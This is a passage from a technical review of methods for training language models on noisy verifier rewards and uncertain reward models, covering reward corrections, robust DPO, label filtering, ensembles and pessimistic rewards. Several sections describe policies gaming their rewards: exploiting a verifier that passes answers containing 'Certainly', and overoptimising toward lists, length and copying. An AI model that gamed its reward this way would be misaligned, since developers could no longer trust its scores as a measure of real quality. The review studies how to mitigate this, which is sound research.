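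In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes $a$, so the corrected advantage is the raw advantage divided by $J$. The update is therefore the same as with raw rewards, a KL penalty $J$ times as strong and a learning rate $1/J$ times as high. Optimisers such as Adam mostly ignore the overall size of the gradients, so with them the main effect of the correction is to weaken the KL penalty.

Suppose a policy starts with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and $\beta=1$. Under Dr. GRPO with correct rewards, that chance would settle at about 40%, but with noisy rewards ($a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$) it would reach only 33%. The correction restores it to 40%, but so does lowering $\beta$ to 0.7 without correcting the rewards. A fair test of the correction would therefore include uncorrected runs with a weaker KL penalty.

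El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models, turning positive scores into 1 and negative scores into 0. They estimated the error rates on 20% of the dataset, altering half of the correct answers to produce wrong ones. On GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen with either of two reward models, and by 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama. On programming problems, where the reward model passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

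The estimated error rates did not predict which reward model was better for training. AceMath-7B-RM had a higher estimated $J$ than the other mathematical reward model (0.59 versus 0.46), but both policies did worse with AceMath-7B-RM, with and without the correction. This may be because the altered answers in the calibration set differed from the policies' own mistakes.

### Forward correction and online estimates

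Cai and colleagues call the rescaled reward the backward correction, because it works back from the observed reward to the true one. To keep GRPO from cancelling it, they divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. They also propose a forward correction, which weights each answer's contribution to the update. An answer that passes gets a weight of $b$ and one that fails gets $b-1$, so with $b=0.2$ the weights are 0.2 and −0.8.

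Right answers then have an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. Wrong answers pass with probability $a$, so their average weight is $ab-(1-a)(1-b)=-J$. On average, training lowers the probabilities of wrong answers and doesn't directly change those of right answers. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, lowering those of the wrong ones raises those of the right ones. The average update points in the same direction as with correct rewards but is $J$ times as large.

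The forward correction needs no estimate of $a$ and does not divide by $J$, so it avoids the very large rewards that the backward correction produces when $J$ is small. The weight is the raw reward minus a constant, $1-b$. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting any constant leaves the average direction unchanged. The value of $b$ still matters because real batches are small and training also uses clipping and a KL penalty.

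The forward correction differs most clearly from ordinary GRPO when nearly all the answers in a group are right. If all 16 are right and the verifier wrongly rejects one, GRPO pushes that answer down 15 times as hard as it pushes up each of the others. With $b=0.2$, the forward correction pushes it down only four times as hard. Unlike GRPO, the forward correction also learns from groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails.

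Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ during training. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and a small language-model verifier, TinyV, rechecks a random sample of the rejected ones. If the checker passes 600 answers and rejects 400, and TinyV accepts 8 of the 40 rejections it rechecks, the estimate is about 80 false negatives among the 400 rejections. Assuming all 600 passes are correct, the estimated false negative rate is $80/(80+600)$, or about 12%. A moving average smooths the estimate and lets it follow changes in the policy.

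If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate is too high. In the example, 320 of the rejected answers are wrong. If TinyV also accepted 10% of those, the estimated rate would rise to about 16%. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's own false positive rate.

The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks when Cai and colleagues trained with these real verifiers. In the "rechecked" column, answers that TinyV accepted received the reward, with no other correction.

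| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | TinyV alone | Checker, rejections rechecked | Rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rewarding the answers that TinyV accepted made three of the four models worse than using the checker alone. But according to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking rejected answers improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who developed TinyV. TinyV's false positives may explain the losses in Cai and colleagues' runs.

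The forward correction also replaces GRPO's group normalisation with a fixed baseline, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from knowing $b$. Cai and colleagues varied the estimate of $b$ in a separate experiment with artificial errors, where the true $b$ was 0.2. Results hardly changed for estimates between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests the change of baseline may matter more than the estimate. The backward correction was more sensitive and did worse when the researchers overestimated the error rates, which makes the rewards too large.

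### Different error rates for different tasks

Correcting with a single pair of error rates mostly rescales the rewards, but using separate rates for different tasks also changes how much weight each task gets. A task with a $J$ of 0.35 gets twice the multiplier of a task with a $J$ of 0.7. Without that adjustment, the policy learns more slowly on tasks where the verifier is worse. The drawback is that the least reliable rewards get the largest multiplier.

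Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained UI-TARS, an agent that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Desktop programs rarely report whether a task has succeeded, so another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged success from the instruction and the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. They trained the agent on the rest with PPO, using the backward correction.

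| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2 points when one model learned all three systems, and 1.4 to 8.5 points when each system had its own model. If balancing the systems were the main benefit, the shared model should have gained more. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that changing the scale of the rewards can itself affect PPO. This may explain part of the improvement. They also write that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but their figures show an increase of at least 10 points.

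Measuring the error rates once, before training, may not be enough. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the judge's errors could change as the agent improves and reaches different screens. They suggest limiting the size of corrected rewards, or ignoring the judge when its confidence is low.

### Correcting preference labels

A labelling error in a comparison swaps the preferred and rejected answers. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the answers, both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, so $J=1-2\varepsilon$.

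Let $\Delta$ be the score of the answer marked as better minus the score of the other one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Label smoothing, a common way to make it less sensitive to errors, gives some weight to the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

For a single comparison with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so it does not push the reward model to be more certain than that. Label smoothing does not recover the original preferences, though. In the earlier example of careless slips, 10% random reversals cut raters' preference for the better answer from 95% to 86%. Smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ then trains the reward model toward 79%, which is even further from the original 95%.

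Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In DPO, the difference in scores is

$$\Delta=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite label gets −0.125. The reward correction gives the same values to a pass and a fail when $a=b=0.1$. In the example, the average weight on the better answer is $0.86\times1.125-0.14\times0.125=0.95$, which is the original preference.

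Label smoothing and robust DPO change the gradient of the ordinary loss in opposite directions. Under the ordinary loss, each label widens the gap $\Delta$ with a gradient of size $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. Label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this gradient, so labels stop widening the gap once $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls to $\varepsilon$. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so labels keep widening the gap however large it gets.

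Robust DPO's loss is therefore correct on average over many labels, but it is risky when each pair of answers has only one label. The loss for a single pair has no minimum, so a flexible model could keep widening the gap between the two answers, even when the label is wrong. Training needs another limit, such as early stopping.

Robust DPO needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Bukharin and colleagues (2024) instead assume that wrong labels are rare. According to El Mansouri and colleagues, this method adds a penalty that lets the reward model treat a small number of comparisons as outliers and give them less weight. The method does not assume that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled, but it can fail when wrong labels are common.

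### Finding and reversing suspicious labels

If a reward model has already learned the general pattern, a label that strongly contradicts it may be a mistake. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use this idea to train simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Like Chowdhury and colleagues, they assume that some labels are reversed at random. They also rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

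RIME keeps a label if the reward model gives it a probability above a threshold, ignores it if the probability is lower, and reverses it for training if the probability is below 0.1%. RIME sets the threshold for keeping labels using the reward model's losses. For example, if every correct label has a probability of at least 90%, a reversed label can have a probability of at most 10%. The threshold is more lenient early in training and when the losses vary widely, because the reward model can give a correct label a low probability when the robot is behaving in a new way.

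A filter based on an untrained reward model would remove labels almost at random. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations before collecting any comparisons. This also prevents a sudden drop in performance when training on comparisons begins.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with up to 30% of the labels reversed. Averaged over the error rates, it clearly beat PEBBLE, the method it builds on, on five tasks and matched it on the sixth. Success at pressing a button, for example, rose from 50% to 86%. They also compared several ways of handling noise with 30% of the labels reversed:

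| Method | Walking (score) | Button pressing | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing made almost no difference, while both methods that removed suspicious labels helped. Even with filtering, RIME needed more data to do well. At this error rate, its success rate at pressing the button rose from only 39% with 10,000 comparisons to 80% with 20,000.

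Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to compare clips of a robot attempting backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. With RIME and only 100 comparisons, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and it did much better than with PEBBLE. This is encouraging because the mistakes came from people, but the experiment covered only one task, which had a clear goal.

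Filtering is riskier when raters disagree for good reasons. If they want different things, filtering with a confident reward model may remove or reverse the minority's labels as if they were mistakes. If most raters make the same mistake, the filter may discard the correct labels.

### When errors depend on the question or answer

The rescaled rewards and robust DPO both assume that the chance of an error is the same for every question and answer with the same true label. Cai and colleagues tested a case where it depends on the answer's format. Their verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, passed 20% of wrong answers in every format, and always gave the same answer the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without a correction but rose to 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

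The corrections can therefore help even when their main assumption is false. However, $J$ was 0.75 for the safer formats and 0.35 for the riskier ones, so the theory of random errors predicts slower learning rather than a decline. The different calculation of advantages may again explain part of the gain. The test was also mild in that no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass.

Exploitable errors are harder to correct. Suppose a verifier passes every wrong answer that contains "Certainly" and no other wrong answers, and 10% of the policy's wrong answers contain the word. Its false positive rate is 0.1, as before, and its false negative rate is 0.2. After the backward correction, wrong answers still earn 0 on average, but those with "Certainly" earn 1.29, while right answers earn an average of 1. The policy can gain more by writing "Certainly" than by being right, and the correction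 has increased the difference.

Cai and colleagues describe this bias as a covariance. Among answers of equal correctness, the verifier's verdict correlates with something the policy can learn to write, and a constant correction does not remove that correlation. They recommend improving the verifier or estimating its reliability separately for different answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the corrections from Cai and colleagues or El Mansouri and colleagues against an exploitable false positive.

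The forward correction also failed when Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as reference answers, even with the true error rates. $J$ is 1 on questions with a correct reference but negative on those with a wrong one, where the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the model's most common mistake. A single correction based on the average cannot reverse the rewards on one set of questions while preserving them on the other. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

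Preference labels have the same weakness. Suppose raters always choose the better answer when it is longer, but choose the worse answer 60% of the time when the better one is shorter. If the better answer is shorter in one comparison out of six, the overall error rate is 10%. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ still ranks the answers correctly when the better one is longer. When the better one is shorter, raters choose it 40% of the time, and the correction lowers this to 37.5%. The model therefore still ranks the longer, worse answer higher, by a slightly larger margin than without the correction.

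Cheng and colleagues included a rater that makes errors of this kind because it pays most attention to the end of each clip. RIME did well, but the test was too easy to show much. On the hammering task, RIME succeeded 71% of the time with this rater and 56% with perfect labels, and the results varied widely between runs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) more directly studied errors that depend on features of the behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that in some settings such errors made a leading method designed for noisy labels perform much worse, and that a method with no explicit noise handling often did better.

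Separate error rates would fix the length example. With $\varepsilon=0.6$ for comparisons in which the better answer is shorter, $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative, and the correction turns the 40% back into 100%. But the developers would first have to discover that length misleads the raters, then collect enough trustworthy labels to tell when the shorter answer is better.

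## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

If each score from a reward model came with an estimate of how far off it might be, developers could see which scores are likely to be wrong. The usual Bradley–Terry reward model provides only the probability that people prefer one answer to another, which is easy to mistake for such an estimate.

### Why a preference probability is not enough

When two answers have the same score, the Bradley–Terry probability is 50%. The answers may be equally good, in which case 50% is correct and more comparisons will not change it. Or they may be proofs in a field the training data never covered, and get the same score only because the reward model has no basis for separating them. A few hundred comparisons in that field might then move the probability to 95%. A large score gap can be just as misleading, because it may come from a spurious feature such as length.

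A single score is even less informative. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 on its own does not indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the noise in a score gap follows a logistic distribution (similar to a bell curve) with its scale fixed at 1. If raters find one pair of answers unusually hard to compare, the reward model can represent that only by giving the two answers closer scores.

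### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or chance in the labels, and it remains however many comparisons people make. For example, when raters split evenly between a short answer and a thorough one, the next person's choice has aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, so more comparisons would reduce it. If nobody has compared any proofs in topology, the reward model's scores for such proofs have epistemic uncertainty.

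The two can be separated by imagining many reward models that all fit the training data. Let $p_k$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to a person preferring answer 1. If a 1 stands for that preference and a 0 for the opposite, the total variance of the label is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Mean}_k\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

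where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$. If every model gives 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models give 5% and the other half 95%, the average is still 50% and the total still 0.25, but about 0.20 is now epistemic. One reward model that gave 50% could not distinguish these cases.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, assumes that each answer has one fixed reward and that the only randomness is in how people choose between answers. Under this assumption, any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some other methods treat the reward itself as random, so their estimates can mix epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the reward.

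### Several reward models

The most common method is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ only in their random choices, such as their initial weights. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

Reward models' scores must be comparable before their standard deviation can measure uncertainty. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. The models have identical preferences, but the standard deviation for each answer is about 7. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls both models toward scores of 1 and −1, so they no longer appear to disagree.

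In a fine-tuning ensemble, all the members start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a separately pretrained model. The members then make more varied mistakes, but developers have to pretrain several models. Either way, scoring an answer with five full models takes five times as much compute as scoring it with one.

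Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. The formula for $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, so reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members.

An ensemble can have more members for the same compute if they share most of the network. *RewardUQ* includes an ensemble of 20 heads, small networks that each turn the same embedding into a score. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a question and answer. The language model runs once per answer, and the heads add little compute. But none of the heads can use information that the embedding leaves out.

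Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ more, because each has its own small set of extra weights throughout the language model and so produces its own embedding. *RewardUQ* uses eight members. They take little storage, but each needs its own pass through the language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which LoRA ensembles were better than ensembles of linear heads at preventing policies from exploiting the reward.

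Dropout needs only one trained model. The model scores the same answer several times, with a random part of the embedding switched off each time, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. In *RewardUQ*, the dropout method scores each answer 20 times, using the reward implied by a policy trained with DPO.

### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer also uses one language model, but it calculates the uncertainty directly. Let $z$ be the embedding of a question and answer. The reward is a weighted sum of its entries, $r=\theta^\top z$. Ordinary training finds the single best set of weights $\theta$, whereas the Bayesian method approximates the whole range of plausible weights with a bell curve. The standard deviation of the reward is then

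$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$. The number $\lambda$ sets how close to zero the weights should be before any data arrive. The factor $w_i$ is largest for pairs whose scores are close, but *RewardUQ* sets every $w_i$ to 1 to make updates cheaper.

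Suppose an embedding has only two entries, one for length and one for the use of diagrams. Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose there are 99 comparisons, each between answers that differ by 1 in length and not at all in diagrams. $H$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with $z=(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with $z=(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, because no comparison has shown how much diagrams matter.

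When every $w_i$ equals 1, the formula uses the embeddings but not the labels, so it measures the amount of evidence but not its quality. For example, the uncertainty about length would be 0.1 whether raters always preferred the longer answer, always preferred the shorter one, or split evenly.

The method takes little compute. According to Hahami and colleagues, it needs one pass through the language model and one multiplication by a square matrix as wide as the embedding. Its weakness is that it treats the embedding as given, so if a flawed proof and a correct one have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score and uncertainty.

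### Reward models that output a distribution

Another approach is to train the reward model to output a range of possible rewards. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer's reward a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the average of $\sigma(g)$, where the gap $g$ between the two rewards follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$. A gap of exactly 3 gives a probability of 95%, but a gap that averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3 gives about 81%.

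The model trains on ordinary comparisons. A wider spread makes a label more probable if the label contradicts the means, and less probable if it agrees with them. Training therefore tends to widen the spread where labels conflict. It can't directly widen the spread for answers unlike any in the data, because there are no labels there to affect it.

Sun and colleagues do not use $s$ as the uncertainty, since a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. They instead measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

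$$\text{overlap}=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 apart have an overlap of 0.14. An answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of many other answers. This could be a drawback in reinforcement learning. An answer with an exceptionally high score overlaps with few others, so it counts as fairly certain unless its distribution is also wide, and overrated answers are likely to have exceptionally high scores.

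A bell curve also hides some kinds of disagreement. If half the raters would give an answer 2 and the other half 8, the mean is 5, a score none of them would give. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) avoids this by learning quantiles, the values below which given shares of the distribution fall. Hahami and colleagues note that the resulting distribution can have several peaks. Quantile regression learns quantiles by penalising errors unevenly. For the 10% quantile, an estimate that is too high is penalised nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also drops the bell curve and has a neural network learn the distribution's shape.

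### Testing the estimates

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a reward model gives its favoured answer an 80% chance of being preferred in a set of pairs, but people prefer that answer in 70% of them, the calibration error for those pairs is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these errors over all levels of probability.

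A well-calibrated estimate can still be of little use. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, so a reward model that gave 50% to every pair would have an ECE of zero. To test the calibration of the uncertainty, the ETH Zurich team turn each score into an interval, $r\pm c\,u$, and work out the highest and lowest preference probabilities that the intervals allow. They then measure how far the actual frequencies fall outside these bounds. Very wide intervals would pass this test but provide little information.

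A more useful test is whether the uncertainty picks out wrong rankings. A ranking counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong rankings, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of those that are confident. The team rank methods by

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about every pair, it scores 0.40. If it is confident about 50 of its correct rankings and only 5 of its wrong ones, it scores 0.46, although its accuracy is the same.

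They tested heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The reward models started from Alibaba's general Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork models of up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. LoRA and dropout needed too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

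The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the heads on the smallest training set. The starting model mattered more than the method. Heads and the Bayesian last layer did much better when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can change the embedding. Most earlier studies started from general models, so their results may understate how well heads and the Bayesian last layer, which take less compute, can work.

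The ECE was usually below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, so the methods differed little in calibration, but the bounds from the heads on the 32-billion-parameter model were much less reliable. Larger reward models were generally more accurate, but the ranking score improved less and less with size, which the ETH Zurich team attribute to overconfidence. They did not train policies with any of the estimates, and RewardBench does not contain the unusual answers that a policy produces after long training against a particular reward model.

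Sun and colleagues tested unfamiliar data more directly. They trained on general conversations and safety questions, then compared the average uncertainty on ordinary chat with that on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. Their model's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar data, while an ensemble of five reward models gave similar values on all the datasets. But an average over a whole dataset does not show whether the most uncertain scores are the wrong ones. RewardBench's hard chat questions would be a good place to check this, because their model ranked only 50% of those pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

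They also reversed increasing shares of the training labels. Their model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell again, as it should if it measures conflict between labels. The fall also shows that a model can become confident in the wrong preferences when most of its labels are wrong in the same way. The ensemble's uncertainty did not rise and fall like this, but that is not necessarily a fault, because disagreement between members is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

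Its overall accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the average of the five, which took five times as much compute.

### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, has an additional source of error because its labels often depend on the policy used to produce them. The policy continues a partial solution many times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A strong policy may correctly finish a partial solution that a weaker one cannot.

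Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two errors. Let $r$ be the score of a partial solution, $q_A$ the chance that the policy that produced the labels would finish it correctly, and $q_B$ the chance for the policy that the reward model is now scoring. Then

$$r-q_B=\underbrace{(r-q_A)}_{\text{the model's own error}}+\underbrace{(q_A-q_B)}_{\text{policy mismatch}}.$$

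If $r=0.75$, $q_A=0.8$ and $q_B=0.5$, the score is 0.25 too high. The reward model's own error is −0.05, and the mismatch adds 0.30.

Qiao and colleagues trained a reward model on problems that combine text and images. Its errors centred on zero for held-out problems similar to the training problems, but they were much larger for a set of geometry problems left out of training. When they used a weaker, 2-billion-parameter policy to continue the solutions, the reward model's scores were too high on average, even for the familiar kind of problem.

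An ensemble can detect the model's own error but not the mismatch between $q_A$ and $q_B$. Its members are all trained on labels that describe policy A, so they can agree closely on $q_A$ even when $q_B$ is much lower. More labels from A would make them agree more. The mismatch is a bias rather than an uncertainty, and it can change throughout reinforcement learning because the policy being scored keeps changing.

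To reduce both errors, Qiao and colleagues train a second network to give more weight to the heads that best predict held-out labels, and then shift some weight toward the heads with lower scores. This reduced the average ECE on four sets of problems from 0.26 to 0.19. Picking the best of 16 answers with the new scores gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary process reward model. However, a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest head's score. If every head gives 0.75 or more, no choice of weights will bring the score down to 0.5, and doing so would require labels from policy B.

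### When all the reward models are wrong together

Agreement between reward models is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuning each one five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully and writing factual summaries of news articles. This produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

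The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

Reward models that shared pretraining also overrated the same answers. When a large reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.2 higher than a single random summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the pick 2.0 higher, and those from different runs only 1.7 higher. A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members share pretraining, therefore understates how doubtful such a pick is.

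Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preferences. It scored best-of-64 summaries above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when they were chosen using a single reward model, 87.3% using the average of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% using the average of a pretraining ensemble.

They also trained policies with PPO. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries. The ensembles again use the average of their five members.

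| Reward model size (parameters) | KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty caused overoptimisation in every column, though the pretraining ensemble's score fell least. At 770 million parameters, only the pretraining ensemble still improved. At 3 billion, both ensembles did clearly better than a single model and about equally well. These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model that produced them could share the smaller ones' mistakes. Judging with Google's PaLM 2, which had no training on these preferences,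 showed more overoptimisation.

Most of the benefit came from averaging the reward models' scores rather than from penalizing disagreement between them. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowered the best-of-64 result for the largest pretraining ensemble from 90.0% to 89.5%. It helped slightly with the smallest reward models and made no consistent difference in policy training.

The ensembles also failed to stop several habits that all their members rewarded. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists, but after training against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. On news articles, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, because a summary with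 fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extend the same rule. Suppose two reward models add 0.9 and 1.1 points for each extra paragraph. For an answer with ten extra paragraphs, they add 9 and 11 points. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a reward of about 8.6 points for length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout may fail in the same way, and recommend methods that measure distance from the training data.

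Distance does not help when the labels are wrong. In Lang and colleagues' software example, raters overrate hidden failures, and five separately pretrained reward models could all learn to do the same. More of those ratings would lower the models' estimated uncertainty, but the hidden failures would keep their high scores.

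## Training a policy on an uncertain reward

An uncertainty estimate affects a policy only once developers build it into the reward. Most do this by lowering an answer's reward where the reward model is unsure, which is called pessimism. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that all three are limits or approximations of a single formula.

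### The pessimistic reward

Suppose an answer's reward has a distribution $p(r)$ instead of a single value. With five reward models, for example, $p$ gives each of their scores a weight of one fifth. Now imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

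$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression in braces then equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

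For example, five reward models might score answer A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B at 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1. At $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the weight on B's lowest score from 20% to 97%. The weighted average falls to −0.87, and adding the penalty of 1.45 for changing the weights gives B a pessimistic reward of 0.58.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |
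| Lowest score | 1.90 | −1.00 | A |
| Exact formula, $\beta=5$ | 2.00 | 2.52 | B |
| Exact formula, $\beta=1$ | 2.00 | 0.58 | A |
| Exact formula, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.98 | −0.84 | A |
| Average minus variance$/(2\beta)$, $\beta=5$ | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |
| Average minus variance$/(2\beta)$, $\beta=1$ | 2.00 | 1.00 | A |
| Average minus variance$/(2\beta)$, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.98 | −17.00 | A |

When $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ costs too much, and the formula gives the average. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. Between these limits, the formula expands into a series,

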